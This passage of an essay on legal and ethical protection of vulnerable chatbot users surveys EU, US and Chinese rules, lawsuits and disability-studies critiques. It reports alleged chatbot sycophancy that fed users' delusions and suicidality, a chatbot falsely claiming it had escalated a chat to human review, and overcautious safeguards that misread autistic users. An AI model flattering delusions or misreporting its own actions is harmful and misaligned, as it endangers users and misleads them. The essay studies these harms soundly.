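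As with the AI Act, only the trader faces a restriction, and the vulnerable consumer can still buy whatever she likes. But the directive sets a much lower bar for harm. An assistant that talked an autistic user into a pointless subscription for ten euros a month might break the directive, but the harm would fall far short of the "significant" harm required by the AI Act.

The directive's list is also looser. "Infirmity" is an old-fashioned word for disability, but "credulity" does not define a group as an age bracket does. The Commission's 2021 guidance on the directive also extends vulnerability to people's circumstances, especially online. The widower is therefore more likely to count as vulnerable under the 2005 consumer directive than under Article 5(1)(b) of the 2024 AI Act. In Compass Banca, a 2024 case, the EU's Court of Justice accepted that cognitive biases may impair even the average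 consumer's decisions.

The legal test is weak because it relies on the "average member" of a vulnerable group. Autistic people, for example, vary so much that a court looking for the average one could easily end up with a stereotype. In its AI Act guidelines, the Commission allows authorities to consider a specific individual where the average is not much use.

### State laws in the United States

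American states have passed laws specifically about chatbots, and these laws most often single out children. Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science, which advises the state's legislature, counted about 100 chatbot bills in 34 states in 2026. According to its *AI Chatbots* (2026), 16 had become law by the end of July, and 10 of those contained specific provisions for minors.

Few of these laws, if any, protect only minors. *Chatbot laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) compared 12 of them, including one from Hawaii that still awaited the governor's signature, and found that they all had the same structure. Companies owe a few duties to every user, typically to disclose that the chatbot is an AI and to respond to signs of self-harm. They owe additional duties to minors, including limits on sexual content and on manipulative ways of keeping them talking.

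The balance between the two differs from state to state. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) compares how often a companion chatbot must remind users that it is not human:

| States | Adults | Minors |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado, Georgia, Iowa, New York, Rhode Island | Every three hours | Every three hours |
| Connecticut, Washington | Every three hours | Every hour |
| California, Idaho, Nebraska, Oregon | No three-hour reminder | Every three hours |

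All of these states also require a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. Georgia and Washington extend the requirement to eating disorders, and Connecticut and Rhode Island extend it to threats against other people.

Several states copied parts of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025). Its strictest duties apply to "a user that the operator knows is a minor". The company must remind that user every three hours to take a break, and must take reasonable measures to prevent the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct. The bill also requires companies to have a suicide protocol that covers all users, and to tell all users that companion chatbots "may not be suitable for some minors".

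SB 243 does not name any group of adults. Disabled adults and adults under guardianship, for whom a court has appointed someone else to make decisions, have the same protection as any other adult. JCOTS lists the provisions that most of the state proposals share, and none of them is specific to either group.

Evidence of harm only partly explains why legislators concentrated on children. JCOTS found documented harm among both adults and minors, and only limited scientific evidence about minors, although it accepts that their stage of development justifies extra safeguards. It also reports that several states wrote laws to fit an exception for "child safety protections" in a White House executive order that otherwise discouraged states from passing onerous AI laws.

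Laws that protect children can also restrict adults. MultiState reports that some states apply their content limits to all users so that companies don't have to check anyone's age. Adults in those states therefore lose access to content the legislature considered unsuitable for children. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that California passed further laws to protect children online in September 2026, including limits on chatbot sessions.

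Most of the laws also depend on the kind of product. They cover companion chatbots and exempt tools for work, research or customer service, although Colorado, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska cover almost any conversational AI open to the public. A typical state law would cover the widower's companion app whether or not anyone considered him vulnerable. This approach is closer to situational vulnerability than to a list of groups. JCOTS thinks it is a mistake to distinguish between products, because people use general-purpose assistants for companionship too.

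Some legislators restrict what companies may offer any user, vulnerable or not. Tennessee prohibits AI systems from presenting themselves as licensed mental health professionals, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026). The rule doesn't require companies to find out anything about their users. The People-First Chatbot Bill, a model law from the privacy group EPIC and two partners, has a similar aim.

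However, a law that covers everyone can be more intrusive than one that names a group. Virginia's legislature considered two chatbot bills in 2026 before sending them to JCOTS for study. One had no special provisions for minors but would have required companies to identify any user who was becoming emotionally dependent and to take steps to reduce the risk. If a user showed signs of a mental health crisis, the company would have had to try to notify emergency services within 24 hours. If the company's detector were no more precise than the one in the invented example of suicidal planning, most of these notifications would be false alarms.

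### China's rules on humanlike AI

China has gone further than the American states in involving other people in a user's conversations. Five Chinese government bodies issued the *Interim Measures* on humanlike interactive AI services in April 2026, and the rules took effect on 15 July. They apply to services that imitate a human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction. Customer service bots, work assistants and study tools are exempt unless they also do both.

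City-Yuwa's Japanese translation of the *Interim Measures* (2026) sets out different duties for three groups:

- **All users** must register and give their age and a guardian or emergency contact. The company must remind them about their usage time after every two hours of continuous use.
- **Minors** may not have virtual relatives, virtual partners or other simulated intimate relationships. Children under 14 need a parent's or guardian's consent for any other humanlike service. Companies must offer a minors' mode in which guardians can receive safety alerts, see an overview of the child's use, block characters and limit spending.
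- **Older people** must receive guidance on healthy use, prominent warnings about risks, and prompt answers to their questions and requests for help.

The rules for older people are mild and don't stop them from doing anything younger adults may do. The emergency contact requirement is more serious, and it applies to adults of any age. The company must intervene and promptly tell the contact if a user is clearly about to attempt suicide, or if it finds that a user has suffered or is facing a major financial loss. A man who has lost his savings may not want a chatbot company to tell his brother. He supplied his brother's number, but this is weak evidence of consent because he couldn't have registered without naming somebody.

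The draft rules that China's internet regulator published in December 2025 restricted older people more than the final rules do. According to the English translation in Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?*, the draft banned companies from simulating an older user's relatives. An older widow could not have talked to an imitation of her late husband, however clearly she understood what it was. That would have been hard paternalism based on age alone. The final rules contain no such ban, but they extend the duty to supply a contact from minors and older people to everyone.

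Neither version gives disabled people a separate category. Dong and Wang (2026), two legal scholars at Xiamen University, consider this a defect in *Precise Regulation in the Field of AI Anthropomorphic Interactive Services*. They object that the rules sort users only by age, whereas under China's Civil Code both age and mental condition determine who can act for themselves. They point to Vietnam's AI law, which forbids using AI to exploit the weaknesses of vulnerable groups and lists those groups as children, older people, disabled people, ethnic minorities and people without legal capacity.

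Dong and Wang describe Vietnam's law as similar to the EU's, in that it names disabled people and restricts those who would exploit them. They propose a different approach for China, where companies would guide users with an intellectual disability or a mental health problem to name a contact person, and would need that person's consent before offering them emotional companionship. Before anyone could use the most immersive features, the company would assess their risk using questionnaires and signs in their behaviour, much as a broker checks whether an investment suits a client. If the assessment and a medical report conflicted, the company would normally follow the more cautious result.

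Dong and Wang would let the user challenge the result and have a human review it. They also say that the contact person should help with decisions and pass on warnings, not act as a barrier to the service. But if a company needs the contact's consent, the contact can block the service by refusing. An adult with depression would need permission to use an app that her equally lonely neighbour could simply download. The EU and Dong and Wang both list disabled people as a vulnerable group, but only Dong and Wang would take a decision away from the people listed.

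### Whom the lawmakers consulted

Disability-led organisations took a visible part in the debate over the EU's AI Act. When the Commission proposed the law in April 2021, its ban on exploiting vulnerabilities covered only those due to age or "physical or mental disability", and only systems used in order to distort behaviour. That November, the European Disability Forum, an umbrella body governed by disabled people, helped draft a joint statement in which more than a hundred civil society organisations asked for a longer list of vulnerabilities and for accessibility requirements.

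The final Act added social and economic situations to the list, covered harmful effects even without a harmful aim, and required providers of high-risk AI systems to meet accessibility standards. Many other groups and members of the European Parliament wanted similar changes, so it is hard to say how much the Forum contributed to them.

Industry had more influence on the final text of California's SB 243 than the bill's original supporters did. State Assembly and Senate staff analysed earlier versions that required independent audits of companies, but the enacted law does not require them. JCOTS reports that the legislature also exempted smart speakers and video games, among other changes that industry representatives had requested, and that many advocacy groups then withdrew their support.

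The Cyberspace Administration of China gave the public about four weeks, until 25 January 2026, to comment on its draft *Interim Measures* (2025) by email or post. This is consultation on Arnstein's ladder, though some contested provisions did disappear. The draft had let guardians ask a company to delete a minor's chat history, and Geopolitechs objected that a parent could delete a sixteen-year-old's only outlet for stress. The final rules let users delete their history and don't mention guardians. They don't explain the change, so nobody can tell from them whose comments mattered. Both China and the EU have joined the UN disability convention, which obliges governments to consult disabled people about laws that concern them.

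JCOTS thanks people from eight organisations for helping with its study for Virginia. The organisations include trade associations for video games and for the computer industry, a group of mothers who campaign against addictive media, and several research and advocacy groups. None is disability-led. JCOTS does advise legislators to "engage affected communities", and suggests seeking the views of young people and youth organisations on the next draft and commissioning a report on participatory methods for writing online safety laws about minors.

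## The case for giving some users extra protection

Many clinicians, bereaved families and safety staff at AI companies want more protection for some adults as well as for children. Tech Justice Law (2026), an American legal group that represents several of these families, published a statement by a parent who said that OpenAI may talk to children but "I can no longer talk to mine". People who argue this way don't have to believe that disabled users are incapable. Their argument has four steps:

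1. People in some groups are more likely than others to come to grave harm.
2. Some of that harm is irreversible.
3. A deluded or acutely distressed person may not be choosing freely, so stepping in is soft paternalism.
4. A company that can foresee the harm has a duty to act.

### Suicide and loneliness among autistic people

Suicide is a leading cause of death among autistic people, according to a 2024 review, *Suicidal Thoughts and Behaviors in People on the Autism Spectrum*. In one of the larger comparisons, Chen and colleagues studied 5,618 autistic adolescents and adults in Taiwan and 22,472 other people of the same ages and sexes. *A 20‐year study of suicide death in a statewide autism population* reports that they found 3.9% of the autistic group had attempted suicide, compared with 0.7% of the others.

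After Chen and colleagues adjusted for demographic differences and other diagnoses, the autistic group's rate of attempts was still about six times as high (hazard ratio 6.07, 95% confidence interval 4.64 to 7.93). Other diagnoses might have explained the difference because many autistic people also have depression or another psychiatric condition.

Smaller studies give much higher and more varied figures, with between 7% and 47% of autistic participants reporting a suicide attempt. In Britain, Cassidy and colleagues found that 66% of 374 adults diagnosed at a clinic had thought about suicide, more than nine times the rate in the general population. Adults who go to a clinic for a diagnosis are often struggling, so 66% is probably too high for autistic adults as a whole. Population studies tend to undercount attempts because they miss those that never reach a hospital. There is little doubt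 that autistic people are at higher risk, but how much higher is uncertain.

*A systematic review and meta-analysis of suicidality* (Newell, Phillips and colleagues, 2023) included "possibly autistic" people because researchers have found high levels of autistic traits among adults who have attempted suicide. Some of these adults have no diagnosis, so a safeguard that depends on users disclosing one would miss them.

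The evidence on loneliness and chatbots is thinner. OpenAI research published in March 2025 found that people who used ChatGPT to express emotions tended to be lonelier, especially if they formed attachments easily. This is a correlation, and lonely people may turn to chatbots more. The finding also concerns users in general, so applying it to autistic adults requires a further assumption.

Loneliness still matters because of its link to suicide. The 2024 review organises much of its evidence around the interpersonal theory of suicide, which holds that people want to die when they feel that they belong nowhere and are a burden to others. On this theory, an assistant could do serious harm by agreeing with a user that nobody would miss them, even if it never mentioned a suicide method.

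### Three lawsuits

Michael Lines, a 34-year-old Californian, alleges that ChatGPT did this to him. His lawyers set out his account in Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), filed on 1 July. Lines started using ChatGPT in 2023 for help with things like meal plans and powerlifting. He was diagnosed with bipolar disorder in 2024, and that autumn he told ChatGPT about the diagnosis and his medication.

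In February 2025, Lines had a manic episode on a plane. On 1 March, he told GPT-4o that he believed he was the son of man, a biblical title for Jesus, but was "worried that I'm just in a crazy delusion". The model replied that doubt was part of the journey. Later that month it wrote to him as Jesus. When he asked it to make people not miss him, it replied that his absence would "shift nothing but the surface". Lines took an overdose, and paramedics found him unconscious several hours later. He spent almost two weeks in hospital and survived.

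Tech Justice Law Project's *Jacob Lee Irwin v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025) is the complaint of an autistic cybersecurity worker from Wisconsin who had no psychiatric history. In May 2025, Irwin became convinced that he had discovered how to travel faster than light, and ChatGPT told him that his paper held up "shockingly well". Over two days he sent it 1,460 messages, about one every two minutes. He spent 63 days in psychiatric hospitals that summer and lost his home. A psychiatrist diagnosed a brief psychotic disorder, "likely driven by AI and chatbot interactions". This is a clinician's opinion, not a court's finding, but it carries more weight than a lawyer's claim. In describing the breakdown, Irwin's lawyers blame ChatGPT's flattery and its memory of earlier chats, and they don't suggest that autism caused it.

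In the third case, the parents of an autistic 17-year-old in Texas sued Character.AI, whose app lets people talk to invented characters, in December 2024. They alleged that its chatbots had encouraged him to harm himself and, after he complained about limits on his screen time, had expressed sympathy with children who kill their parents.

No court appears to have decided whether a chatbot caused any of these injuries. The cases stood as follows in late 2026:

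- **Lines:** OpenAI called the situation heartbreaking and said it was reviewing the complaint. It had not answered the specific allegations by mid-September, according to the commentator Brinsa, in *Personalization Gave a Delusion Somewhere to Grow*.
- **Irwin:** His case is one of a group that a San Francisco court is handling together. When a judge agreed to coordinate the first twelve in February, he put them on hold until a trial judge was assigned, as MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reported.
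- **Character.AI:** The company and Google agreed in January to settle several families' lawsuits. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October, and its chief executive partly blamed legal problems, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). Bankruptcy normally pauses any remaining claims against a company.

Families have had some success at an earlier stage. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of the claims in another case against Character.AI proceed, without deciding whether they were true. The judge was not yet prepared to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech.

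Lines's and Irwin's lawyers both cite OpenAI's admission that an update made GPT-4o too flattering. OpenAI withdrew that update in late April 2025. Brinsa notes that the dates don't fit Lines's case, because his worst conversations took place in March. They don't fit Irwin's well either, since his crisis came in May. If flattery harmed these men, it probably came from GPT-4o's ordinary behaviour rather than one faulty update, which is arguably worse for OpenAI.

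### When a choice isn't free

Lines is an even easier case for a soft paternalist than Mill's traveller at the damaged bridge, because Lines himself told GPT-4o that he might be deluded. This gave GPT-4o an opening to provide the information that Feinberg thought others should supply. Telling Lines that he might be manic and should call his doctor would have answered the question he had raised without overriding his will.

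Much of the protection Lines needed was hardly paternalistic. An assistant that declines to speak as God doesn't interfere with anyone's liberty in Dworkin's sense, and the user can keep talking to it. Lines's lawyers report that when he asked ChatGPT in October 2025 to let him "speak with the I AM", it replied that it couldn't impersonate a divine being.

A user who is certain and doesn't want to hear otherwise is a harder case. An assistant has only what he types, while a clinician can examine him, talk to his family and see him again the next day, so the assistant is less able to judge whether his choice is voluntary. Defenders of protection reply that failing to intervene can be a worse mistake than intervening needlessly. An assistant that wrongly interrupts a novelist writing about a messiah can apologise and continue, but if it fails to intervene and a user dies, the mistake can't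 be reversed.

Lines himself now wants more protection. *OpenAI faces suit after bipolar user's brush with death* (So, 2026) quotes him as saying that "we are all vulnerable to OpenAI's neglect", and that this is much worse for people with bipolar disorder or schizophrenia. He combines Fineman's universal account of vulnerability with the group-based one. His support for safeguards is good evidence that some disabled people want them, but lawsuits underrepresent people whom safeguards have needlessly annoyed, because they rarely sue.

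### What a company can foresee

In negligence law, a company's liability depends on whether it could reasonably have foreseen the kind of harm that occurred, and whether it took reasonable care to prevent it. The company can be liable even if it didn't know in advance who the victim would be. A carmaker can't tell which customers will have to brake suddenly, but it must give all of them working brakes.

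There is fairly good evidence that OpenAI could have foreseen this kind of harm. It has acknowledged that its safeguards work less reliably in long conversations. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, Adler (2025) analysed more than a million words of conversation between ChatGPT and Allan Brooks, who came to believe that the fate of the world was in his hands. Adler found that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages to Brooks. This shows that the company had the means to detect the problem, though it doesn't prove that anyone there saw a flag at the time.

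Brooks also reported it. ChatGPT told him it had sent the conversation for human review, which it cannot do. When he wrote to OpenAI's support team himself, they explained how to change the name ChatGPT called him. A user had now told OpenAI that such things could happen, so the company no longer needed to foresee them.

Some of the figures in Lines's complaint are less convincing. His lawyers calculate that 800,000 users a week showed signs of psychosis or mania, but OpenAI's estimate of 0.07% of 800 million users comes to 560,000. They also infer that GPT-4o probably handled about 73% of critical conversations badly. They base this on a score from a deliberately difficult test of a later model, which is weak evidence of how often GPT-4o failed in ordinary use.

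Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) proposes that Congress write a duty of care into law, but only for minors. Companies would have to test their chatbots for foreseeable harm to children and publish the results. The group's arguments, that companies can quietly drop voluntary commitments and have a strong incentive to keep users engaged, apply equally to adults.

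Lines's lawyers argue that OpenAI owes the duty to every foreseeable user. The measures they request would also apply to everyone. These include clear warnings about psychological dependency, quarterly audits by an independent monitor, and an automatic end to any conversation about methods of self-harm or suicide. Ending those conversations might not have helped Lines, who mostly wrote things like "take me home please". It could also leave a suicidal person alone at the worst moment. Brinsa thinks the failure began weeks earlier, when GPT-4o treated Lines's fear of being deluded as one more thing to interpret.

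His lawyers also argue that the missing safeguards amounted to disability discrimination. They say OpenAI denied Lines equal service by offering everyone the same product even though it was more dangerous for people with severe mental health conditions. On this view, which is close to the social model of disability, a safeguard is like the ramp at the library.

### From a group's risk to one person's judgement

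The argument is weakest between its first and third steps. Suicide statistics show that autistic people are at higher risk, but soft paternalism only justifies interfering with choices that aren't fully voluntary, and being at risk isn't evidence that a person's choices are less voluntary. Firefighters have a high risk of injury, but we don't conclude that they can't make their own decisions. In the Taiwanese study, about 96% of the autistic group had not attempted suicide, and those who had may have been capable of managing their money, work and friendships.

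A rule that protected only autistic users would also miss most of the people in danger. *A 20‐year study* puts the share of autistic people at about 2%. If the Taiwanese rates held in a population of a million, 780 of the 20,000 autistic people would have attempted suicide, along with 6,860 other people. The rule would miss about nine in ten of the people who attempted suicide, while covering more than 19,000 autistic people who did not.

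Defenders can reply that they would use group membership to interpret warning signs, not to replace them. Lines's lawyers take this approach when they say that GPT-4o should have flagged someone with a history of bipolar disorder who made grandiose claims for weeks and then became suicidal. This could work because flags are more often right in a higher-risk group. About 12% of the flags from the hypothetical detector described earlier were right, but in a group with six times the risk, about 45% would be.

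That is a large improvement, but if the detector wrongly flagged 3% of the group's members who were not at risk, instead of 1%, only about 21% of its flags would be right.

Some of the excess risk may also come from how other people treat autistic people. Chen and colleagues adjusted for demographics and psychiatric diagnoses, but that doesn't remove the effects of bullying, rejection or a health service that can't communicate with autistic patients. If a person feels like a burden because others treat him as one, a safeguard that singles him out could make the feeling worse.

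Someone whom stigma has made suicidal needs help as urgently as anyone else who is suicidal, but the cause of the risk affects what kind of help would work. Sending an autistic user to a crisis line is less useful if the person who answers mistakes a flat voice for calm. Partly for this reason, researchers have worked with autistic people to develop suicide questionnaires and safety plans.

### The cost of waiting

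Defenders also argue that a company can't wait for proof that a particular user is in danger, because the proof may come too late. Lines, for example, wrote "I took enough" minutes before he lost consciousness.

A rough calculation shows how far this argument goes. Suppose that a safeguard applies to everyone a detector flags. Let *p* be the chance that a flagged person is really at risk, *e* the chance that the safeguard then prevents the harm, *H* how bad the harm is, and *c* the cost of the safeguard to each person flagged. The safeguard does more good than harm if

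*p* × *e* × *H* > *c*

With the invented detector, *p* is about 0.12. If the safeguard works one time in ten, it is justified only if the harm is at least 83 times as bad as the inconvenience. A death is far more than 83 times as bad as seeing an unwanted helpline number, so the defenders are clearly right in this case, and would be even if the detector were much less accurate.

The same reasoning doesn't justify acting on a diagnosis alone. Lines told ChatGPT about his bipolar disorder months before his crisis, and restrictions starting then would have limited a good deal of ordinary advice. OpenAI could have intervened later without waiting for his last message. He showed warning signs for about four weeks in March, starting when he asked whether he was deluded, and a safeguard that responded to those signs could have worked without information about his diagnosis.

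Stronger safeguards also have greater downsides. If an assistant alerts a relative, the user may lose their privacy, and a user with an abusive family may suffer much greater harm. People who learn that a frank message can lead to a call to a relative may also stop writing frankly, and the detector would then find fewer of the people it was meant to protect.

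## The disability-studies case against protection decided by others

Writers in disability studies, an academic field that grew out of disabled people's activism, mostly accept that some users need extra protection, but they object to other people deciding what it should be. They think who designs the safeguards matters as much as the safeguards themselves, and they ask for a share of the power to decide and for support in using it.

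### "Nothing About Us Without Us"

The American activist James Charlton took the title of *Nothing About Us Without Us* (1998) from a slogan he heard in South Africa in 1993. Two leaders of the disability movement there had heard it from an Eastern European at a conference. The book draws on interviews with more than fifty disability activists in ten countries. The activists claim that they "know what is best for themselves and their community". Charlton argues that poverty, powerlessness and institutions make disabled people dependent on others, and that paternalism surrounds them from the day they become disabled until they die. He considers help useful only when it leads to empowerment.

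One of them, Joshua Malinga of Zimbabwe, described a conference in Winnipeg held by Rehabilitation International, a body run mostly by professionals. Only 200 of the 5,000 delegates were disabled. These 200 demanded half the seats on the executive committee, and when the conference overwhelmingly refused, they and some supporters founded Disabled Peoples' International.

Even if the professionals on that committee had decided well, the disabled delegates would still have had reason to question its right to make decisions about their lives.

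The claim that disabled people know best is riskier because it can be false. A woman who has lived with bipolar disorder for ten years knows how a manic episode begins and what she can bear to hear during one. She doesn't know from experience what dose of her medication would kill her, or how often people who write as she does end up in hospital. A company should ask a doctor about those things. But doctors have no special expertise in whether an assistant should phone her brother, since that depends on how much privacy she would give up to be safer.

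Activists can also leave people out. Charlton admits that his book mostly leaves out people with mental and cognitive disabilities, who together form the largest category of disabled people. Almost all the activists he interviewed told him that people with mental illness were the most isolated and faced the worst discrimination in their countries. Safeguards in AI assistants affect people with mental and cognitive disabilities more than most.

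### What the UN disability convention requires

The UN disability convention makes the slogan a legal duty. Article 4(3), reproduced in *Article 4 General obligations* by the UN's commission for Western Asia (ESCWA), says that governments "shall closely consult with and actively involve persons with disabilities" through their representative organisations. The duty covers laws and policies that carry out the convention, and any other decisions on issues relating to disabled people.

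The committee that monitors the convention explained what this means in the UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities' *General comment No. 7* (2018):

- Disabled people must lead, direct and govern a representative organisation, and make up a clear majority of its members. Organisations "for" disabled people, such as service providers, don't qualify, because their own interests may conflict with those of the people they serve.
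- Governments should consult these organisations before they approve a law or policy, and early enough to affect the result.
- Officials should give priority to the organisations' views on issues that directly concern disabled people, and afterwards explain how they considered those views.
- If officials think a measure doesn't call for consultation, they have to prove that it would not affect disabled people disproportionately.
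- Possible remedies for a failure to consult include delaying a decision or quashing it.

The Committee lists neurodiverse people, including autistic people, among those governments must involve. Calling an adult vulnerable can shift the burden of proof onto that adult, but the Committee's rule puts it on the authority that wants to exclude disabled people.

The convention does not bind OpenAI or Anthropic, because it applies to governments, and the United States has signed it but never ratified it. The convention is still a useful standard for judging how the companies consult people. The Committee wants disabled people's organisations to have the right to nominate their own representatives. OpenAI chose the members of its council on wellbeing, so the council would fall short of that standard even if every member were disabled.

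The Committee is less clear about how much power these organisations should have. Most of the comment describes consultation, after which officials may disagree if they give reasons. But one paragraph extends the duty to "partnerships, delegated power and citizen control", which are the top three rungs of Arnstein's ladder.

Critics of consultation also ask whom these organisations represent. The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities concedes that umbrella bodies can speak only for their member organisations, and only on matters the members have decided together. It gives families' organisations a role, mainly in helping their relatives speak for themselves, which is hardest for people with high support needs. No organisation could speak for every autistic user of ChatGPT, but the clinicians OpenAI consults don't represent their patients either, and an organisation's members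 can at least vote out its leaders.

Sharing power would not necessarily weaken safeguards. Disabled people's organisations played a decisive part in negotiating the convention, which requires governments to prevent exploitation, violence and abuse, and to have independent authorities monitor services for disabled people. These rules restrict institutions, but some disabled people want limits on users too, as Michael Lines does in his lawsuit. A company would have to ask other people with bipolar disorder to find out whether they agree with him.

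### Dignity of risk

The phrase "dignity of risk" comes from *The Dignity of Risk and the Mentally Retarded* (Perske, 1972), whose title uses the professional term of the time for people with intellectual disabilities. The essay describes a study trip to Sweden and Denmark, where staff had begun to let people with these disabilities take ordinary risks. A young man with Down's syndrome worked a punch press that could have crushed his hand. Members of a Stockholm youth club had to find their own way to its clubroom in the city centre.

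Perske argues that people who never take such risks develop less and lose some of their sense of dignity, and that others come to think less of them. He describes a ten-year-old who wandered away from an American institution in freezing weather. Two teenage residents asked to join the search, and staff passed the request up the hierarchy before agreeing. The teenagers found the boy. Staff then realised that they had 75 other teenagers who could have helped.

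Sheltering people in institutions deprived them of much more than chances like this. Perske mentions institutions that kept men and women apart, sometimes for life. Malinga grew up in an institution where, he told Charlton, staff decided when residents ate and slept, and forbade them to have sex. The staff planned for him to become a cobbler, but a newly hired teacher noticed that he learned easily and encouraged him to go to school. He eventually ran the institution.

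Institutions also did not reliably keep people safe, so many residents gave up their freedom without receiving the safety they were supposed to get in exchange. *Christmas in Purgatory* (1966), an exposé of American institutions for people with intellectual disabilities, went to legislators and mental health commissioners in the hope of shocking them into reform. The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities reported in 2018 that abuses were still occurring in psychiatric and residential institutions.

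Perske offers no data on outcomes. He reports that the factory workers mostly lived up to their foremen's expectation that they would be safe, but he gives no accident figures. Professionals can also impose risk on people for their own good, just as they can impose safety. In Perske's account, leaders of the Stockholm clubs would take members to an amusement park and then arrange to be "called away", so that the members had to manage alone. A member who hated this had no more say in it than a resident locked in a ward.

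Perske asked for a "fair and prudent" share of normal risk, suited to each person's abilities. Many of the things people discuss with an assistant, such as travelling alone or leaving a job, involve this kind of risk. He complained that some local governments demanded special exits and an outside fire escape for a house where disabled people would live, but not if a professional's family lived in the same house. An assistant would apply a similar double standard if it discouraged a disabled user from taking a trip it would help anyone else plan.

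Some clinicians have extended the idea of dignity of risk to suicide, though suicide is not a normal risk. *dignity of risk* (2011), a post on a health care ethics blog, discusses patients with chronic depression who are always suicidal to some degree. When a cure was out of reach, clinicians asked these patients and their families about their goals and how much risk they could tolerate. Sometimes it seemed better to live with a recognised risk than to focus mainly on eliminating it. But these clinicians knew their patients and had discussed the risk with them. An assistant talking to a suicidal stranger has no such understanding, so the post gives it no reason to hold back from protecting that person.

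### How experts can misread autistic people

In *On the Ontological Status of Autism*, the autistic sociologist Damian Milton (2012) argues that when an autistic and a non-autistic person misunderstand each other, the failure belongs to both of them. He calls this the double empathy problem. Autistic people have this experience all the time, whereas non-autistic people find it unusual. Psychologists have often explained autistic people's social difficulties as a lack of "theory of mind", the ability to work out what others think and feel, but Milton thinks this describes only half of the problem.

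According to Milton, non-autistic people's attempts to empathise with autistic people are often "wildly inaccurate". Autistic people can find these attempts invasive, especially when they say the other person is wrong and are ignored. He thinks many autistic people understand non-autistic society better than it understands them, because they need that understanding to get by. In *The double empathy problem* (2018), he accepts that autistic people can also struggle to understand other people's intentions.

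Milton's 2012 essay contains no data, but later research offers some support. *I Hadn't Thought About That* (Rizvi, Bolds and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that autistic people have high rapport with one another, which would be surprising if they simply lacked social ability. But people can have rapport without correctly judging each other's state of mind, so this evidence doesn't prove that an autistic rater would be better at spotting a crisis.

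The double empathy problem could get into a safeguard through the ratings used to train it. Suppose non-autistic clinicians write a guide to the signs of distress, and a company trains its model on conversations they have rated. In one, an autistic woman sends eleven long messages about a change to her bus timetable. The clinicians would worry if most of their patients did this, so they rate her as agitated, but she is enjoying working out a new route. The model learns to respond to messages like hers by asking whether she is all right. When she replies, "I'm fine. Answer the question," it offers her a helpline, because it has also learned to treat curt replies as a sign of distress.

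A model trained with the same guide could fail to recognise someone in real danger. An autistic man might calmly mention, between two questions about his tax return, that he has decided not to be here next month. If the clinicians expect despair to sound desperate, the model may learn to answer the tax questions without responding to that statement. Milton's argument therefore supports making safeguards more accurate, which would mean more protection for some autistic users.

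If clinicians all misread autistic users in the same way, they would agree with each other more often, so measuring their agreement, as OpenAI did, would not reveal the mistake. Rizvi and colleagues describe earlier research suggesting that other kinds of AI make such mistakes. For example, voice analysis software may label autistic people's speech "monotonous", and hiring software may take a lack of eye contact for a lack of confidence.

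When the woman says she is fine and the assistant doesn't believe her, she may also suffer what the philosopher Miranda Fricker calls testimonial injustice. This happens when prejudice leads a hearer to give someone's word less credit than it deserves. One of Fricker's main examples is the jury in *To Kill a Mockingbird*, which disbelieves Tom Robinson because he is black. A company would do the woman a similar wrong if it discounted what she said about herself because it assumed autistic people lack insight.

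Disbelief is not always unjust. A psychiatrist may have good reason to doubt a manic patient who says he has never felt better, and Fricker does not count an honest mistake made without prejudice as testimonial injustice. But taking users at their word can also protect them. Lines would have been safer if GPT-4o had taken his fear of being deluded seriously.

### How protection kept people out of research

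Rules meant to protect disabled people from abusive research can also keep them out of studies that would benefit them. Ethics committees did have good reasons to protect them. *Challenges and best practices for recruiting families of children with intellectual disabilities* points to two American scandals. Researchers at the Willowbrook State School deliberately infected children with hepatitis, and researchers at the Jewish Chronic Disease Hospital injected patients with live cancer cells without telling them what the injections contained.

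Kargodorian, Christidis and colleagues (2026), in *How often do Australian government-funded interventional trials exclude adults with intellectual disability?*, examined the registry records of 685 trials from 2022 to 2024. They looked for direct exclusions, based on diagnosis or mental capacity, and for indirect ones that would affect many people with intellectual disabilities.

| Whom the trial excluded | Share of trials |
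|---|---|
| People unable to consent | 17.4% |
| People with certain diagnoses | 13.1% |
| People with an intellectual disability, by name | 4.8% |
| People below some level of cognitive capacity | 10.1% |
| People who could not read and write English | 12.3% |
| People whom research staff judged unsuitable | 9.2% |
| Nobody, on any of the grounds studied | 53.0% |

Of the 119 trials that excluded people who couldn't consent, only one specified an assessment of that ability. In the rest, staff could apparently decide without one. Under Australian ethics guidance, researchers should assess each person individually and support people in making their own decisions. Some adults whom researchers presume incapable can consent if they get simpler materials and more time.

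American trials may exclude even more people. *Opening the door to university health research* describes a review of 248 trials funded by the US National Institutes of Health. The review found that 74.6% were likely to exclude adults with intellectual disabilities, often through reading or technology requirements.

In the Australian sample, mental health trials were especially likely to explicitly exclude people with intellectual disabilities, and 8.2% did so. Firman, Bigham and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers and Facilitators to Participation in Psychosocial Research*, note that people with intellectual disabilities are more likely than others to have mental health problems. Doctors therefore have less evidence about which treatments work for them.

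Kargodorian and colleagues didn't judge whether each exclusion was justified, and registry records don't show who took part. Some exclusions are sensible, because a person who can't understand that a drug might damage their liver can't consent to that risk. The team left out most early-phase trials, where safety is the main concern, partly for this reason. But physical danger can't fully explain the exclusions, because Firman and colleagues report that researchers also exclude people with intellectual disabilities from interviews and surveys.

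*Knowledge, perceptions and experiences of risk to sexual violence* examined dangers faced by adults with intellectual disabilities in Cape Town, South Africa. The facilities that helped recruit them let adults take part only if their families consented. Perversely, a relative could therefore stop a woman from telling researchers about abuse, including abuse by that relative. Capri and Coetzee (2012) argue in *On the unethicality of disablism* that excluding people because of impairment can itself be unethical, since it presumes they are incapable and may hold back improvements in their care.

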